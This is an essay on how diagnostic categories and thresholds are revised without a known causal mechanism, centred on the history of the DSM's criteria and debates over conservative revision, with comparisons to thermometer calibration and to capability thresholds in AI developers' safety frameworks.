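# Revising risk categories and thresholds before their mechanisms are understood

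## Categories and thresholds defined without a known mechanism

People often have to sort cases by risk before anyone knows what causes the harm. Doctors sorted fevers by their rhythm, daily or every third day, long before they knew about parasites and bacteria. Psychiatrists still work this way with nearly all mental disorders, and AI developers do something similar when they decide at what level of ability a model becomes dangerous. Their schemes use descriptive categories, based on observable signs rather than causes, and thresholds, the points at which a case counts as belonging to a category and prompts a response. The missing mechanism in psychiatry is the process that produces the illness, and in AI it is the path from a model's capability to actual harm.

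When the mechanism is unknown, the people who maintain categories and thresholds have to revise them on indirect evidence, and they disagree about how to do it. That disagreement is most fully documented for the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM). Clinicians use it to diagnose patients, insurers to decide what to pay for, and researchers to choose whom to study.

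### Five symptoms out of nine

The manual's rule for a major depressive episode shows how a descriptive category works. It lists nine symptoms: depressed mood, loss of interest or pleasure, a change in weight or appetite, sleeping too little or too much, agitation or slowed movement, fatigue, feelings of worthlessness or excessive guilt, trouble concentrating or deciding, and recurrent thoughts of death or suicide. A person qualifies with at least five of them, including depressed mood or loss of interest, nearly every day over the same two weeks. *Evaluation of major depression in a routine clinical assessment* reproduces further conditions from the manual's 2000 text. The symptoms must cause significant distress or impair the person's life, and they must not be the direct effect of a drug or of a medical condition such as an underactive thyroid.

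The rule specifies which symptoms to count, how long they must last, and how many are needed for a diagnosis. It leaves the cause open, so a man who became depressed after losing his job and a woman whose depression had no apparent trigger get the same diagnosis. According to *Depression sum-scores don’t add up*, roughly 1,000 different combinations of symptoms qualify, and some of them have no symptom in common. This is possible even though a diagnosis requires five of nine symptoms, because three of the nine items cover opposites. For example, one patient can have low mood, insomnia, weight loss, agitation and fatigue while another has loss of interest, oversleeping, weight gain, slowed movement and guilt.

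The threshold of five symptoms has a traceable history but no derivation. In 1957, the physician Cassidy and his colleagues required six of ten symptoms for a study of manic-depressive illness. When a colleague asked him decades later how he had picked six, he replied that it had sounded about right. Psychiatrists at Washington University in St. Louis reworked his list for criteria they published in 1972. They dropped constipation, since most constipated people are not depressed, and required five of eight symptoms for a definite case, apparently without comparing five with the alternatives. Robert Spitzer, who led the work on the manual's third edition, drew on their criteria. In *Dr. Robert Spitzer*, the psychiatrist Daniel Carlat recalls asking him in 2007 where the five came from. Spitzer answered that his committee had asked clinicians and researchers how many symptoms they would want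 to see, and had settled on five "because four just seemed like not enough. And six seemed like too much." He added that field trials had not helped because there was no sharp dividing line to find.

According to *The Major Depression Inventory for diagnosing according to DSM‐5 and ICD‐11*, the World Health Organization's *International Classification of Diseases* required four of ten symptoms for a diagnosis of depression in its tenth edition and five of ten in its eleventh. A person with four of these symptoms could therefore be diagnosed under the tenth edition but not the eleventh.

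A biological test could in principle settle the matter by showing whether people with four symptoms have the same abnormality as people with five, but no such test exists. In *On Validators for Psychiatric Categories*, the philosopher Miriam Solomon (2022) mentions brain images and immune markers as candidates for depression, but these miss many people who have the disorder (low sensitivity) and flag many who do not (low specificity). The exceptions she gives, narcolepsy and Huntington's disease, now belong more to neurology than to psychiatry.

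### Reliability, validity and validators

Without a known cause, psychiatrists judge a category by two properties. The first is reliability, the extent to which different assessors put the same case in the same category. It used to be poor. Solomon cites a 1949 study by Philip Ash in which clinicians agreed on individual diagnoses only about 20% of the time. In 1970 researchers compared hospitals in New York and London, because American doctors seemed to be admitting far more people with schizophrenia. *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* (Surís, Holliday and North, 2016) reports that much of the gap came from differences in how the doctors diagnosed, and that London doctors would have given a diagnosis of manic-depressive illness to many of the patients whom New York doctors considered schizophrenic. Explicit counting rules were a remedy for this, because doctors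 who may never agree about a patient's inner conflicts have a fair chance of agreeing on whether she has slept badly for two weeks.

Researchers usually report reliability as a statistic called kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two assessors agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means that the assessors agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agree. In the field trials for the manual's fifth edition, major depressive disorder had a kappa of 0.28. If chance alone produced agreement on half the cases, the assessors would have agreed on 64% of them. The figure is low, but Surís and colleagues point out that these trials used ordinary clinicians with checklists and ordinary patients, whereas earlier trials relied on standard diagnostic interviews. The figure is therefore probably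 a fair reflection of everyday practice but weak evidence that the criteria had become less reliable than earlier ones.

Assessors can measure reliability without knowing anything about causes, so they learn nothing about causes from a high reliability score. For example, they could sort patients by weekday of birth with near-perfect agreement, but this would not help them predict who will recover.

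The weekday scheme lacks validity, which is how far a category tracks a real difference that supports prediction or treatment. Where doctors know the cause, they can check validity directly, for instance by looking for the bacterium in a patient with suspected tuberculosis. Psychiatrists have to rely on validators, which are evidence from outside the defining criteria. In 1970 Eli Robins and Samuel Guze, two of the St. Louis psychiatrists, proposed five sources of such evidence: clinical description, laboratory studies, separation from other disorders, follow-up of patients over time, and studies of their families. Laboratory studies did not end up providing any. By 2019 the American Psychiatric Association's list had grown to eleven validators, with six marked as high priority, including family history, course of illness and response to treatment. Solomon notes that the association has not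 published a justification for ranking those six above the rest or indicated how much more weight they should get.

Robins and Guze illustrated their method by arguing that schizophrenia with a good prognosis was not really schizophrenia. Relatives of the patients who did badly were more likely to have schizophrenia, while relatives of the patients who did well were more likely to have mood disorders. The criteria did not include family history, so this difference suggested that the split was more than a convention. But some patients in the "poor prognosis" group recovered, and some had relatives with mood disorders. Robins and Guze expected better criteria to produce cleaner results, but according to Solomon, this has not happened in the fifty years since.

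A validator can show that a group of patients is not arbitrary, because membership predicts something that the criteria did not already contain, but it cannot show that a single process underlies the group. The same evidence may support several ways of dividing patients, and different validators sometimes favour different boundaries. In schizotypal personality disorder, for example, family studies support a narrower definition than clinical symptoms do. Depression has some evidence under all eleven headings. It runs in families to some extent, is more common among women and poor people, and tends to come back. Yet the drugs that help some depressed patients also help some people with anxiety or bulimia, so a good response to them is weak evidence of which disorder a patient has.

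Researchers can also use validators to test a threshold, as Kendler and Gardner (1998) did for the five-symptom rule in *Boundaries of Major Depression*. They interviewed 2,163 female twins from a Virginia registry about depressive symptoms in the past year, and interviewed most of them twice more over about five years. They then tested how well the number of symptoms predicted a later episode of major depression in the same woman and major depression in her twin. The risk should jump between four and five symptoms if five marks the edge of a distinct illness, but climb steadily if the rule cuts a continuum.

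A woman's risk of later depression and her twin's risk of depression both rose steadily with the number of symptoms the woman had. Both risks were already significantly higher when she had only three or four symptoms than when she had no depressive syndrome. A straight line fitted both relationships well, and adding a break anywhere did not significantly improve the fit. The strongest sign of a break was between six and seven symptoms, and it appeared only for the women's own later episodes. The two-week minimum duration did not mark a clear threshold either, since episodes of 5 to 13 days also predicted later depression and depression in the twin.

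The sample was narrow, all white women from one state's registry. Kendler and Gardner claimed only that the manual's criteria do not find the boundary of a distinct depressive illness, not that no such illness exists. They also counted later episodes and affected twins by the manual's own definition of major depression, because they had no better measure. Even so, the result fits what Spitzer told Carlat. The line at five symptoms is a convention, and people just below it are also at some risk.

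### The manual from 1980 to 2013

The DSM originally included causes. Its first two editions, of 1952 and 1968, appeared while psychoanalysis dominated American psychiatry, and the first classed many disorders as "reactions" to stress. DSM-III deliberately dropped this approach. Psychiatrists of rival schools could use a purely descriptive manual without first agreeing on a theory, and Surís and colleagues argue that a mistaken theory of the cause leads to misguided treatment. The table lists the main editions since then and the number of diagnoses in each.

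| Edition | Year | Diagnoses | Notable changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSM-III | 1980 | 265 | Explicit criteria, neutral about causes |
| DSM-III-R | 1987 | 292 | End of the hierarchy under which one disorder could rule out another |
| DSM-IV | 1994 | 297 | "Clinically significant distress or impairment" added across the criteria |
| DSM-5 | 2013 | 298 | End of the system of separate diagnostic axes; Asperger's disorder absorbed into autism spectrum disorder |

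The St. Louis group had developed criteria for about a dozen disorders and tried to validate them. DSM-III then made the largest expansion, applying the same format to 265 disorders before most of the evidence existed. According to Surís and colleagues, nobody has established the reliability and validity of most of the added disorders.

The planners of DSM-5 hoped to bring causes and neurobiology into the definitions, but after a 14-year process the manual remained descriptive. A text revision followed in 2022, and in January 2026 the American Psychiatric Association published a plan for the next edition. KIOS's *It's the foundation of psychiatric diagnosis* (2026) reports that Maria Oquendo, who chairs the committee in charge, told reporters that perhaps the most salient criticism of the manual is that it does not address causes. The plan makes room for biological markers, though the committee's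 vice chair acknowledged in Psychiatric Times' *A New and Improved DSM* (2026) that some may not yet be ready for use with patients.

### Faults that both sides accept

People who disagree about how to revise the DSM largely agree about what is wrong with it. *The six most essential questions in psychiatric diagnosis* (Phillips, Frances and colleagues, 2012) brought together about two dozen psychiatrists, philosophers and other scholars while DSM-5 was in preparation. In his introduction, Phillips listed the points that virtually all of them accepted.

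The categories contain mixed cases, as the depressive episode shows, and they overlap heavily. Comorbidity, the presence of two or more diagnoses in one person, is so common that it raises doubt about whether these patients have two illnesses or one illness that the manual has split. Without a mechanism, it is hard to tell which. Many other patients fit no category. Solomon cites an estimate that about half of outpatient diagnoses do not meet any explicit set of criteria and are given a residual label such as "unspecified".

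Findings from genetics and neuroscience do not match the categories in DSM-5. Genes associated with schizophrenia are also associated with bipolar disorder and autism, which the manual treats as separate conditions. Most diagnoses fail the tests that Robins and Guze set for a valid diagnosis. The criteria can also hinder the search for better ones, because a researcher who recruits only patients with five or more symptoms cannot learn whether those with four have the same illness.

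Phillips's list also includes the point that findings in genetics and neuroscience are themselves unsettled, so there is no finished alternative to adopt. This point matters a good deal for what people conclude from the others. Both camps accept the list, but one infers that the manual should change as little as possible and the other that it should change a great deal.

### The counterpart in AI

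Companies that build the most capable AI models face a similar problem. Several of them publish safety frameworks, which are policies that link levels of ability to tests and safeguards. A capability threshold is a level at which such a policy, or a government's rule, requires stronger protection, such as tighter security against theft of the model or stricter limits on what the model will answer. Suppose a model answers hard questions in virology better than most specialists. For this to lead to harm, a person with bad intentions would have to use the model, obtain the materials, carry out laboratory work that the test didn't cover, and avoid detection. The developer has to set a threshold based on the score, even though the score is evidence about only one of these steps. Other types of threshold raise much the same difficulty.

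Whoever maintains a scheme like this, in either field, has to decide whether to change it when the evidence about the mechanism is indirect. If they do change it, they have to decide whether to revise one cut-off, a whole category, or the principle behind the scheme. The direction of the change may also matter, because lowering a threshold, which brings more cases in, may not need the same evidence as raising it, which lets some out.

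Conservative revision means making few, small changes to a scheme, each only on strong evidence. A precautionary threshold is set low, so that doubtful cases count as dangerous. Someone who wants to be careful may find that the two conflict.

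## The case for changing little

Allen Frances, the psychiatrist who chaired the DSM-IV task force, became the most prominent defender of conservative revision while DSM-5 was in preparation. In the exchange that Phillips and colleagues published, he accepted much of the criticism of DSM-IV but still argued for leaving most of the manual unchanged.

### What a change can cost

Frances argued from the premise that nobody knows which changes would help science. The five-symptom rule for depression is an example. Kendler and Gardner's twin study found that risk rises steadily with no clear break at five symptoms, so a committee couldn't use that result to choose a different threshold. Six would be another convention, and everyone would have the trouble of switching to it. As Phillips summarizes the reasoning, if the categories don't match current science and altering them won't improve the match,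 the committee may as well wait until there is some scientific guidance.

A change can also make new findings hard to compare with old ones. Suppose one team has spent ten years following patients who met the 1994 criteria, and another team starts a study with looser criteria. If the second group recovers more often, the treatment may be better, or the looser criteria may have included people who were less ill. Losing the comparison matters less if the old findings were never very informative. For example, an average recovery rate for a whole category is not very informative if the category mixes several illnesses.

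Frances gave most weight to the consequences for patients. A DSM diagnosis affects who gets treatment, who pays for it, who receives disability benefits, and whom a court can commit to hospital. A new diagnosis might attract research funding, but he thought this could not justify adding one that also led doctors to give unnecessary and possibly harmful drugs to people without the illness. The people who write the criteria have little control over how doctors use them, and Frances expected many doctors to read them loosely, so he wanted the wording to be as restrictive and precise as possible.

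Frances wrote that for most diagnoses the evidence from validators is equivocal and inconsistent, and that the scientific arguments on each side of a decision about where to draw a boundary are almost always about equal. He thought a committee should then ask whether the change, as ordinary doctors will apply it, is more likely to help patients or hurt them. If that is also close to even, he would keep what is already there, because ties and near-ties should "always go to incumbency."

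Switching has drawbacks even when the new version is slightly better, so the tie rule keeps the existing version unless the improvement outweighs them. But if the evidence is as ambiguous as Frances believed, near-ties will be common, and a committee that follows his rule will usually keep what it has, including material from earlier committees that required much less evidence.

### Waiting for causes

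Michael Cerullo, a psychiatrist at the University of Cincinnati, argued that without overwhelming evidence against psychiatry's existing framework, DSM-5 should make only small changes, each with good empirical support. That framework goes back to Emil Kraepelin, who classified patients by their symptoms and the course of their illness. Cerullo drew on the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who described scientists as working within a shared framework until they make important findings that it cannot accommodate. Some people wanted the manual to define disorders by their causes and by biomarkers, which are measurable biological signs such as a protein in the blood. Cerullo replied that psychiatry had no biomarkers and might be decades away from real causal models. He also doubted that biomarkers would overturn the framework if they were found. He thought doctors would more likely add laboratory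 tests to a system that still needed symptoms and history.

Kuhn's account of how scientists behave is a rather weak basis for telling a committee what to do. Cerullo's practical worries are stronger because they don't depend on Kuhn. Even a minor change in the criteria can greatly alter how many people have a diagnosis, insurers may use a change as a reason to deny coverage, and many diagnoses have legal consequences.

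Joseph Pierre, a psychiatrist at UCLA, argued that revision should come after discoveries about causes, and that "etiologic discoveries do not need a new DSM" (quoted by Phillips and colleagues). His main example was a proposal to add "psychosis risk syndrome", a diagnosis for people, mostly young, who have milder symptoms that sometimes precede a psychotic illness. Researchers studying prevention in this group had already standardised their criteria for recruiting participants, so they could continue without an entry in the manual. The entry would have given clinicians a label that was often wrong. In some studies, as many as 84% of the people identified had not developed a psychotic illness two years later, and the risks and benefits of treating them were unknown. Supporters of the proposal read the same studies more optimistically and hoped that a place in the manual would attract research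 money.

Pierre added that he would have accepted the diagnosis if a substantial majority of these people had gone on to develop psychosis, even if nobody knew how best to treat them. So reliable prediction would have been enough for him, without a known cause. His claim that research can do without a new manual also depends on researchers being free to recruit outside the old one. Those studying psychosis risk had done so, but researchers who recruit by the DSM criteria have not, and Phillips notes that this conflict remained largely unresolved. He mentions only one proposal for overcoming it, a programme of the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) that ignores the DSM categories.

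### Push and pull

Neither Cerullo nor Pierre specified how good an alternative scheme would have to be to justify replacing the present one. Kenneth Kendler, of the twin study, and Michael First, a former editor of DSM-IV, proposed a condition in 2010. They distinguished between two ways of revising a classification. A committee can keep the basic assumptions and make incremental changes, or it can discard them and start again, for example by defining disorders by cause instead of by symptoms. Starting again puts a heavy burden on the manual's users. Clinicians have to learn a new system, new assessment procedures are needed, and data from before and after the change are no longer comparable.

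Kendler and First therefore thought that replacing a diagnostic scheme successfully requires both widespread dissatisfaction with the old scheme and a compelling alternative. The alternative must solve the old scheme's main problems and have advantages that are more than theoretical. In 2010 they saw plenty of dissatisfaction but no alternative that was compelling enough, and they warned that psychiatrists who switched too early could go through all the disruption only to find serious flaws in the new scheme as well.

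They regarded DSM-III as a successful replacement for DSM-II. Critics had created pressure for change by attacking DSM-II as unreliable and tied to unproven psychoanalytic theories. The explicit criteria of the 1970s, including those of the St. Louis group, offered an alternative that researchers had already widely adopted before DSM-III used the format. This precedent only partly meets the condition, because psychiatrists had tested the method of counting symptoms but not most of the diagnoses to which DSM-III applied it.

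Kendler and First also doubted that research would find the kind of causes a cause-based manual would need. Twenty years of genetic research had produced strong evidence against the idea that the major disorders contain subtypes each caused by a gene with a large effect. Even a single known cause can produce very different illnesses. Syphilis of the brain, for instance, can look like psychosis, mania, depression or dementia. If most disorders have many interacting causes, as Kendler and First suspected, a committee that waits for a single cause of each disorder may never find one.

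The push-and-pull condition is more flexible than waiting for causes, since a rival scheme could meet it by predicting outcomes or guiding treatment better, even without a theory of causes. It is still hard to meet, because people have to use a rival scheme to show that it works better, and insurers, clinics and researchers mostly use the existing manual.

### Evidence requirements in DSM-IV and DSM-5

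Well before this debate, Frances's DSM-IV task force required substantial scientific evidence for any change, whether it would extend or reduce the manual's reach. The task force feared that without a high and explicit standard, revisions would be destabilising and depend on personal whim. The number of diagnoses barely rose. Because the standard applied to changes, diagnoses already in the manual didn't have to meet it.

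The planners of DSM-5 originally hoped to change much more than they did. From the late 1990s they held workshops on how neuroscience could shape the manual and on whether to replace some categories with dimensions, scales on which people have more or less of a trait. Some ideas had good support. For example, statistical studies backed dimensions for personality traits, and research on animals and brain imaging pointed towards regrouping the anxiety and trauma disorders. But *What kind of science for psychiatry?* reports that when the manual had to be written, the evidence was insufficient to guide and justify major changes. It also reports that the vested interests of theoretical schools or the demands of clinical practice sometimes prevailed over the evidence. Caution about evidence was therefore only one reason DSM-5 changed so little.

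The American Psychiatric Association's board and the DSM-5 task force required strong scientific justification for new diagnoses and changes to criteria. A Scientific Review Committee assessed the specialist work groups' proposals and, according to *DSM-5 Clinical and Public Health Committee* (2014), strongly influenced the association's decisions. Its reviewers used rating forms, prioritized certain validators, and expected stronger evidence for larger changes. Under such a rule, a committee can clarify an ambiguous phrase on modest evidence but needs much more to add a new disorder.

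Evidence that a category is valid does not show what will happen when clinicians start using it. Because diagnostic changes affect practice, the board set up a second body, the Clinical and Public Health Committee. Some of its most complicated deliberations concerned parts of the diagnoses of major depression, autism spectrum disorder, catatonia and substance use disorders. *The DSM-5 Clinical and Public Health Committee (CPHC)* reports that the members agreed unanimously that future revisions need external review. They also recommended keeping separate committees for scientific merit and for clinical and public health impact. Having served on one, they were not neutral judges of whether such committees are worthwhile, but the separation fits Frances's view that a change can have a respectable scientific basis and still hurt patients.

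These reviews did not stop every weakly supported change. DSM-IV had required that some symptoms of attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) cause impairment before the age of seven. DSM-5 requires only that several symptoms appear before the age of twelve, so more people can qualify. *A review of changes to the attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder age of onset* rated the research behind the new wording as having a high risk of bias, applying poorly to the question, or both. The research also gave no estimate of how raising the age and dropping the impairment requirement would together affect the number of people diagnosed. The reviewers concluded that the committee could have left the criterion alone, or at most raised the age and kept the impairment requirement.

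The ADHD case also shows why it is difficult to match the evidence to the size of the change. The edit changes little text but widens a common diagnosis, so a committee that measures size by the amount of rewording will ask for too little evidence. The committee could measure size by the number of people affected only if it had the estimate that was missing.

### Proposals one at a time

After DSM-5 appeared in 2013, the association stopped revising the whole manual at once. First (2016), in *Adopting a continuous improvement model for future DSM revisions*, credited the old approach with helping the manual's users communicate in standard terms. But knowledge advances faster for some disorders than for others, and a new edition requires decisions about what to change whether or not the evidence is ready. Psychiatric Times' *Public Comment Period Opens for First Set of New Proposals* points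 out that digital publishing lets the association distribute a change immediately at almost no cost, so each revision can follow a particular scientific advance. The association appointed a Steering Committee in 2014 and opened a website for proposals in 2017.

Anyone can submit a proposal. If the Steering Committee thinks it is likely to meet the criteria for approval, it sends the proposal to one of five review committees, each covering a broad area such as neurodevelopmental disorders or serious mental illness. If the review is favorable, the proposal returns to the Steering Committee. The public can comment on it, and the association's Board and Assembly must approve it before it enters the manual.

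The evidence a proposal needs depends on what it would change. At a 2018 workshop, the committee's leaders said they wanted substantial evidence for changing a set of criteria, adding a diagnosis or deleting one, the website Progress in Mind reported. They would accept less for corrections and clarifications if the proposal clearly explained the advantages and disadvantages. Kendler, by then a vice chair of the committee, recommended submitting the evidence for changes to criteria as a detailed table that covers the patients, methods and key results and grades quality from 1 to 5.

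The validators that proposals must address come largely from Kendler's earlier work. Rodríguez Puente (2026), in *The DSM validation method and its decision points*, describes how in 1980 Kendler turned Robins and Guze's five kinds of evidence into a list of eight validators, which the association later adopted with some adjustments. Kendler grouped the validators by when they occur relative to the diagnosis. Illness in the family comes before it, other features accompany it, and the response to treatment follows it. The six that the association treats as high priority include impairment, stability of the diagnosis over time and biological markers, though psychiatry has very few such markers.

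Kendler wanted classification to depend less on expert consensus and more on evidence. He acknowledged, however, that validators leave some questions open. The data do not show which validators should count for more when they conflict, or how much reliability is worth giving up for greater validity. Rodríguez Puente argues that committees need value judgements to settle these questions. A strict evidence rule limits these judgements, but committees still have to make some.

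*Iterative Revision of the DSM* (Appelbaum, Leibenluft and Kendler, 2021), an interim report by the Steering Committee's chair and two vice chairs, counts 29 proposals in the first three years, from November 2017 to November 2020.

| Outcome by November 2020 | Number |
|---|---|
| New diagnosis: prolonged grief disorder | 1 |
| Modified criteria: avoidant/restrictive food intake disorder | 1 |
| Changes to explanatory text: schizophrenia and intellectual disability | 2 |
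| New codes that are not diagnoses: suicidal behaviour and non-suicidal self-injury | 2 |
| Returned for more data and not yet resubmitted | 17 |
| Too little information for a review | 2 |
| Text changes passed to the team preparing the 2022 text revision | 2 |
| Text change that the association's board rejected | 1 |
| Still in initial review | 1 |

Nineteen of the 29 proposals stalled for lack of data or information. Six had led to changes, and only two of those changed the criteria for a diagnosis. The process is clearly hard to get through, but it is impossible to tell from these numbers whether it holds back the right proposals, because nobody knows what would have happened if the association had adopted the seventeen it sent back.

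The proposal on suicidal behaviour shows how the committee could meet a practical need without creating a disorder. Its sponsors wanted a new diagnosis. The committee agreed that clinicians should be able to record suicidal behaviour, but pointed out that it occurs alongside many diagnoses and sometimes without any. It therefore added a code to the manual's section on other conditions that may need clinical attention, and created a parallel code for non-suicidal self-injury.

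### How prolonged grief disorder got in

Prolonged grief disorder is intense, disabling grief that continues long after a death, for at least a year in adults. DSM-5 had listed a version of it, called persistent complex bereavement disorder, among conditions that needed further study. A major research group then proposed prolonged grief disorder as a full diagnosis and supplied data from after 2013.

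The review committee wanted more data, and it wanted to hear from the other major group that studied the condition in adults and from experts on grief in children. In June 2019 the association brought these researchers together for a one-day workshop with an independent panel, which Appelbaum and colleagues believe was a first in the history of the DSM. The participants agreed on a set of criteria and on a way to test them against existing data. Both groups that studied adults ran the analyses and reported that the results supported the criteria. After further review, the committee amended the criteria, posted them for public comment and adjusted some wording. The Steering Committee, the Board and the Assembly then approved them, more than two and a half years after the original submission.

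This was a much more careful procedure than the one that produced the five-symptom rule for depression. Still, the groups that tested the grief criteria had helped write them, although the independent panel and the review committee checked the outcome. Analyses of existing research samples also provide little evidence of how often family doctors will give the diagnosis to bereaved patients, the sort of consequence that worried Frances most.

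Appelbaum and colleagues were satisfied with the outcome but acknowledged the limits of the process. Earlier studies of a proposed disorder often use somewhat different criteria from the final ones, so there may be no data on whether clinicians can apply the final criteria reliably. Few research groups can afford the large studies that a new diagnosis requires, and there may never be enough of these studies for rare conditions. It was also unclear whether anyone would do the work needed to delete an outdated diagnosis. They reported that the process works best when the major groups in a field reach consensus before submitting a proposal. Kendler had wanted evidence to replace consensus, but in practice a proposal seems to need both.

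### DSM-IV's three exceptions

By Frances's account, DSM-IV departed from strict conservatism three times, by adding bipolar II disorder (depression with a milder form of mania), adding Asperger's disorder, and rewriting the criteria for attention deficit disorder. Diagnoses then rose far beyond what the task force had intended. Frances wrote that the ratio of bipolar diagnoses had at least doubled and that autism diagnoses had grown twenty-fold. In 2012 he still thought the task force had made each decision for excellent reasons. He could not say that the decisions were mistakes, or that they had clearly done more good than harm.

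Frances's figures don't isolate the effect of the manual. He blamed drug marketing for much of the rise in bipolar and attention deficit diagnoses, and a count of diagnoses can't separate people whom doctors used to miss from people who should never have been diagnosed. His account does show that, as chair of the task force, he failed to foresee how clinicians and drug companies would use three changes he considered well founded.

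Frances concluded that if good reasons and substantial evidence cannot prevent such surprises, a committee should be even more cautious and make fewer changes. But the same experience also counts against the DSM-IV rule, which required scientific evidence in favour of a change, because all three changes met that requirement. Nobody could have predicted an advertising campaign from more studies showing that bipolar II runs in families. A committee worried about overdiagnosis needs evidence about how doctors will use a category, and needs to keep watching after the change takes effect.

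Drawing a conservative lesson from the three exceptions has a further problem. If nobody can tell after almost twenty years whether they helped more people than they harmed, it is also unclear whether leaving them out would have been better. The harms of adding a diagnosis are at least partly visible in patients' records and prescriptions, but people who would have benefited from a diagnosis a committee rejected are much harder to count. Frances's presumption in favour of the existing manual may still be reasonable, but he had no measured comparison to support it.

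In the same exchange, Warren Kinghorn, a psychiatrist at Duke University, raised a related objection to Frances's view that revisions should do no harm, asking who should decide what counts as harm. People may disagree about whether it is worse for a patient to miss out on treatment or for a healthy person to take a drug for years. Kinghorn added that drug marketing or cultural ideals could influence whoever makes the decision without their noticing. Frances called the criticism "devastatingly accurate" and said that it had no real answer. As a practical step, he suggested that a single professional association should no longer control the manual and that the NIMH should supervise an open and inclusive process, although he thought the NIMH might focus too much on research.

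The three exceptions also reveal an oddity in Frances's rule about near-ties. If nobody can tell whether a change's benefits outweigh its harms, the change is a near-tie, or close to one. Under the rule, Asperger's disorder should therefore have stayed out of the manual in 1994, when it was a proposed addition, but the same uncertainty would have been a reason to keep it in 2013, when it was already there.

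## Whether small improvements add up

Frances defended small changes mainly as a way to avoid harm. A more hopeful argument is that small changes add up if each one is tested. Kendler (2009) reasoned in *An historical framework for psychiatric nosology* that if every revision of a manual improves on the last, the manual will eventually describe mental illness correctly, even if its first categories were partly accidents of history.

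Kendler took the idea from the history of the thermometer. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, described in his 2004 book *Inventing Temperature* how people learned to measure temperature before they had a sound theory of heat. He called the process epistemic iteration. Investigators start with a measure they know is imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first.

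### Thermometers without a theory of heat

People first judged heat by touch. They noticed that fluids seemed to expand when things felt warmer, and they built thermoscopes, which showed the expansion but had no numbered scale. At first they could check a thermoscope only against their own sensations, so they would not have believed it unless the two roughly agreed. Yet people soon trusted it over their sensations. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic loops and measurement realism*, gives the example of caves, which feel warmer in winter although they are warmer in summer. People trusted the thermoscope because its results were more consistent across places and observers.

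A numbered temperature scale needs fixed points, which are events that always happen at the same temperature. Early thermometer makers had none in common. Edmond Halley complained in 1693 that each workman marked his thermometers by his own standard, according to NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book. Boiling water, a seemingly obvious choice, gave readings that varied with the vessel, the gas dissolved in the water and the position of the thermometer, so investigators had to find the conditions that gave the steadiest readings.

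A thermometer's fixed points don't determine its readings between them. Suppose a maker marks 0 at freezing and 100 at boiling and divides the tube evenly. When a mercury thermometer made this way reads 50, one filled with alcohol reads 44 and one filled with water reads 26. To find out which liquid expands evenly with temperature, an investigator would have to plot each liquid's expansion against the true temperature, which requires a thermometer already known to be accurate. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. Scientists use a law X = f(Y) to infer a quantity X that they can't observe from a quantity Y that they can, but they can't test the law without knowing X.

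In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to get around the problem by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water. He expected the mixture to end up halfway between the two, at 40 degrees on his 80-degree scale. The mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so he declared mercury the best. But his method assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at any temperature. According to NYU's notes, John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixtures were really hotter than De Luc had calculated, while René-Just Haüy's implied that they were cooler. Both Dalton and Haüy thought heat involved a material substance called caloric, an idea physicists later abandoned.

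Henri Victor Regnault made progress in the 1840s by testing whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other, a property he called comparability, without trying to show that any of them gave the true temperature. Mercury thermometers failed this test at high temperatures. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of one kind of glass read 360.5°C and another made of a different glass read 354°C. Two air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C. The test required almost no theory beyond the assumption that a thing has only one temperature at a time. Although his own results had discredited mercury thermometers, Regnault used them inside his air apparatus to correct for the air in some thin tubes, because their errors at those temperatures were too small to matter.

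Comparability did not prove that air thermometers were right. If several types had passed the test while disagreeing with one another, or if none had passed, Regnault would have had no answer. According to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable*, investigators still needed trained judgement about when the agreement was good enough to build on. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then set out to define temperature independently of any particular thermometer.

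Regnault's test is close to a test of reliability, and sorting patients by weekday of birth would also be reliable. His test was informative about thermometers because mercury thermometers failed it and because there was already good reason to connect expansion with heat. Agreement between different methods is harder to get by accident, and it settled a dispute about very high temperatures, which the potter Josiah Wedgwood had measured by how much pieces of clay shrank in a furnace. According to NYU's notes, Chang's view is that the standards used by Wedgwood's critics were each as poorly founded as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was that they agreed with each other.

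### From thermometers to diagnoses

Kendler wanted a method that could recover from a bad start, because so much of psychiatry's start was luck. From DSM-III to DSM-IV, the manual's criteria for schizophrenia gave special weight to certain hallucinations, such as voices that comment on what the patient is doing. Psychiatrists in Heidelberg had singled out such symptoms in the 1930s. One of them, Willy Mayer-Gross, was Jewish and fled in 1933 to London, where he influenced several British psychiatrists, including John Wing, who later relied heavily on the Heidelberg symptoms in a standard interview. Robert Spitzer read about the interview, was impressed by how reliably assessors could rate the symptoms, and put them into the research criteria on which DSM-III was based.

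Kendler also imagined replaying the last 10,000 years a thousand times. He expected chemists to arrive at the same periodic table nearly every time, and doctors to recognise at least some diseases, such as insulin-dependent diabetes, fairly consistently. He left open how often psychiatrists would come up with anything like major depression.

In mathematics, repeating a calculation can correct a bad first guess. To find the square root of 2, take any positive guess x, replace it with the average of x and 2/x, and repeat. Starting from 1, this gives 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.4142. Starting from 10 takes longer (5.1, 2.75, 1.74, 1.44, 1.4145) but leads to the same number. Kendler claimed that diagnosis could work in the same way. Progress might be slow, but "the logic is relentless" as long as every revision improves on the one before.

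The square-root method works because every step uses the number 2, which defines the target. Psychiatrists have no such number and must rely on validators. The starting point can matter even in mathematics, since a negative guess leads to −1.4142 instead of 1.4142.

For Kendler's claim to hold, he said, psychiatrists must broadly agree on what diagnosis is for and which validators count, and each revision needs convincing evidence that the new criteria do better on those validators than the old ones. If social, psychodynamic and genetic schools take turns rewriting the manual to suit their own theories, it will change back and forth without improving. Kendler expected psychiatry's progress to fall somewhere between this and the steady improvement of the thermometer, with committees sometimes giving slightly more weight to one validator and slightly less to another. He thought these "wobbly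 iterations" would slow progress without stopping it, provided the shifts stayed small.

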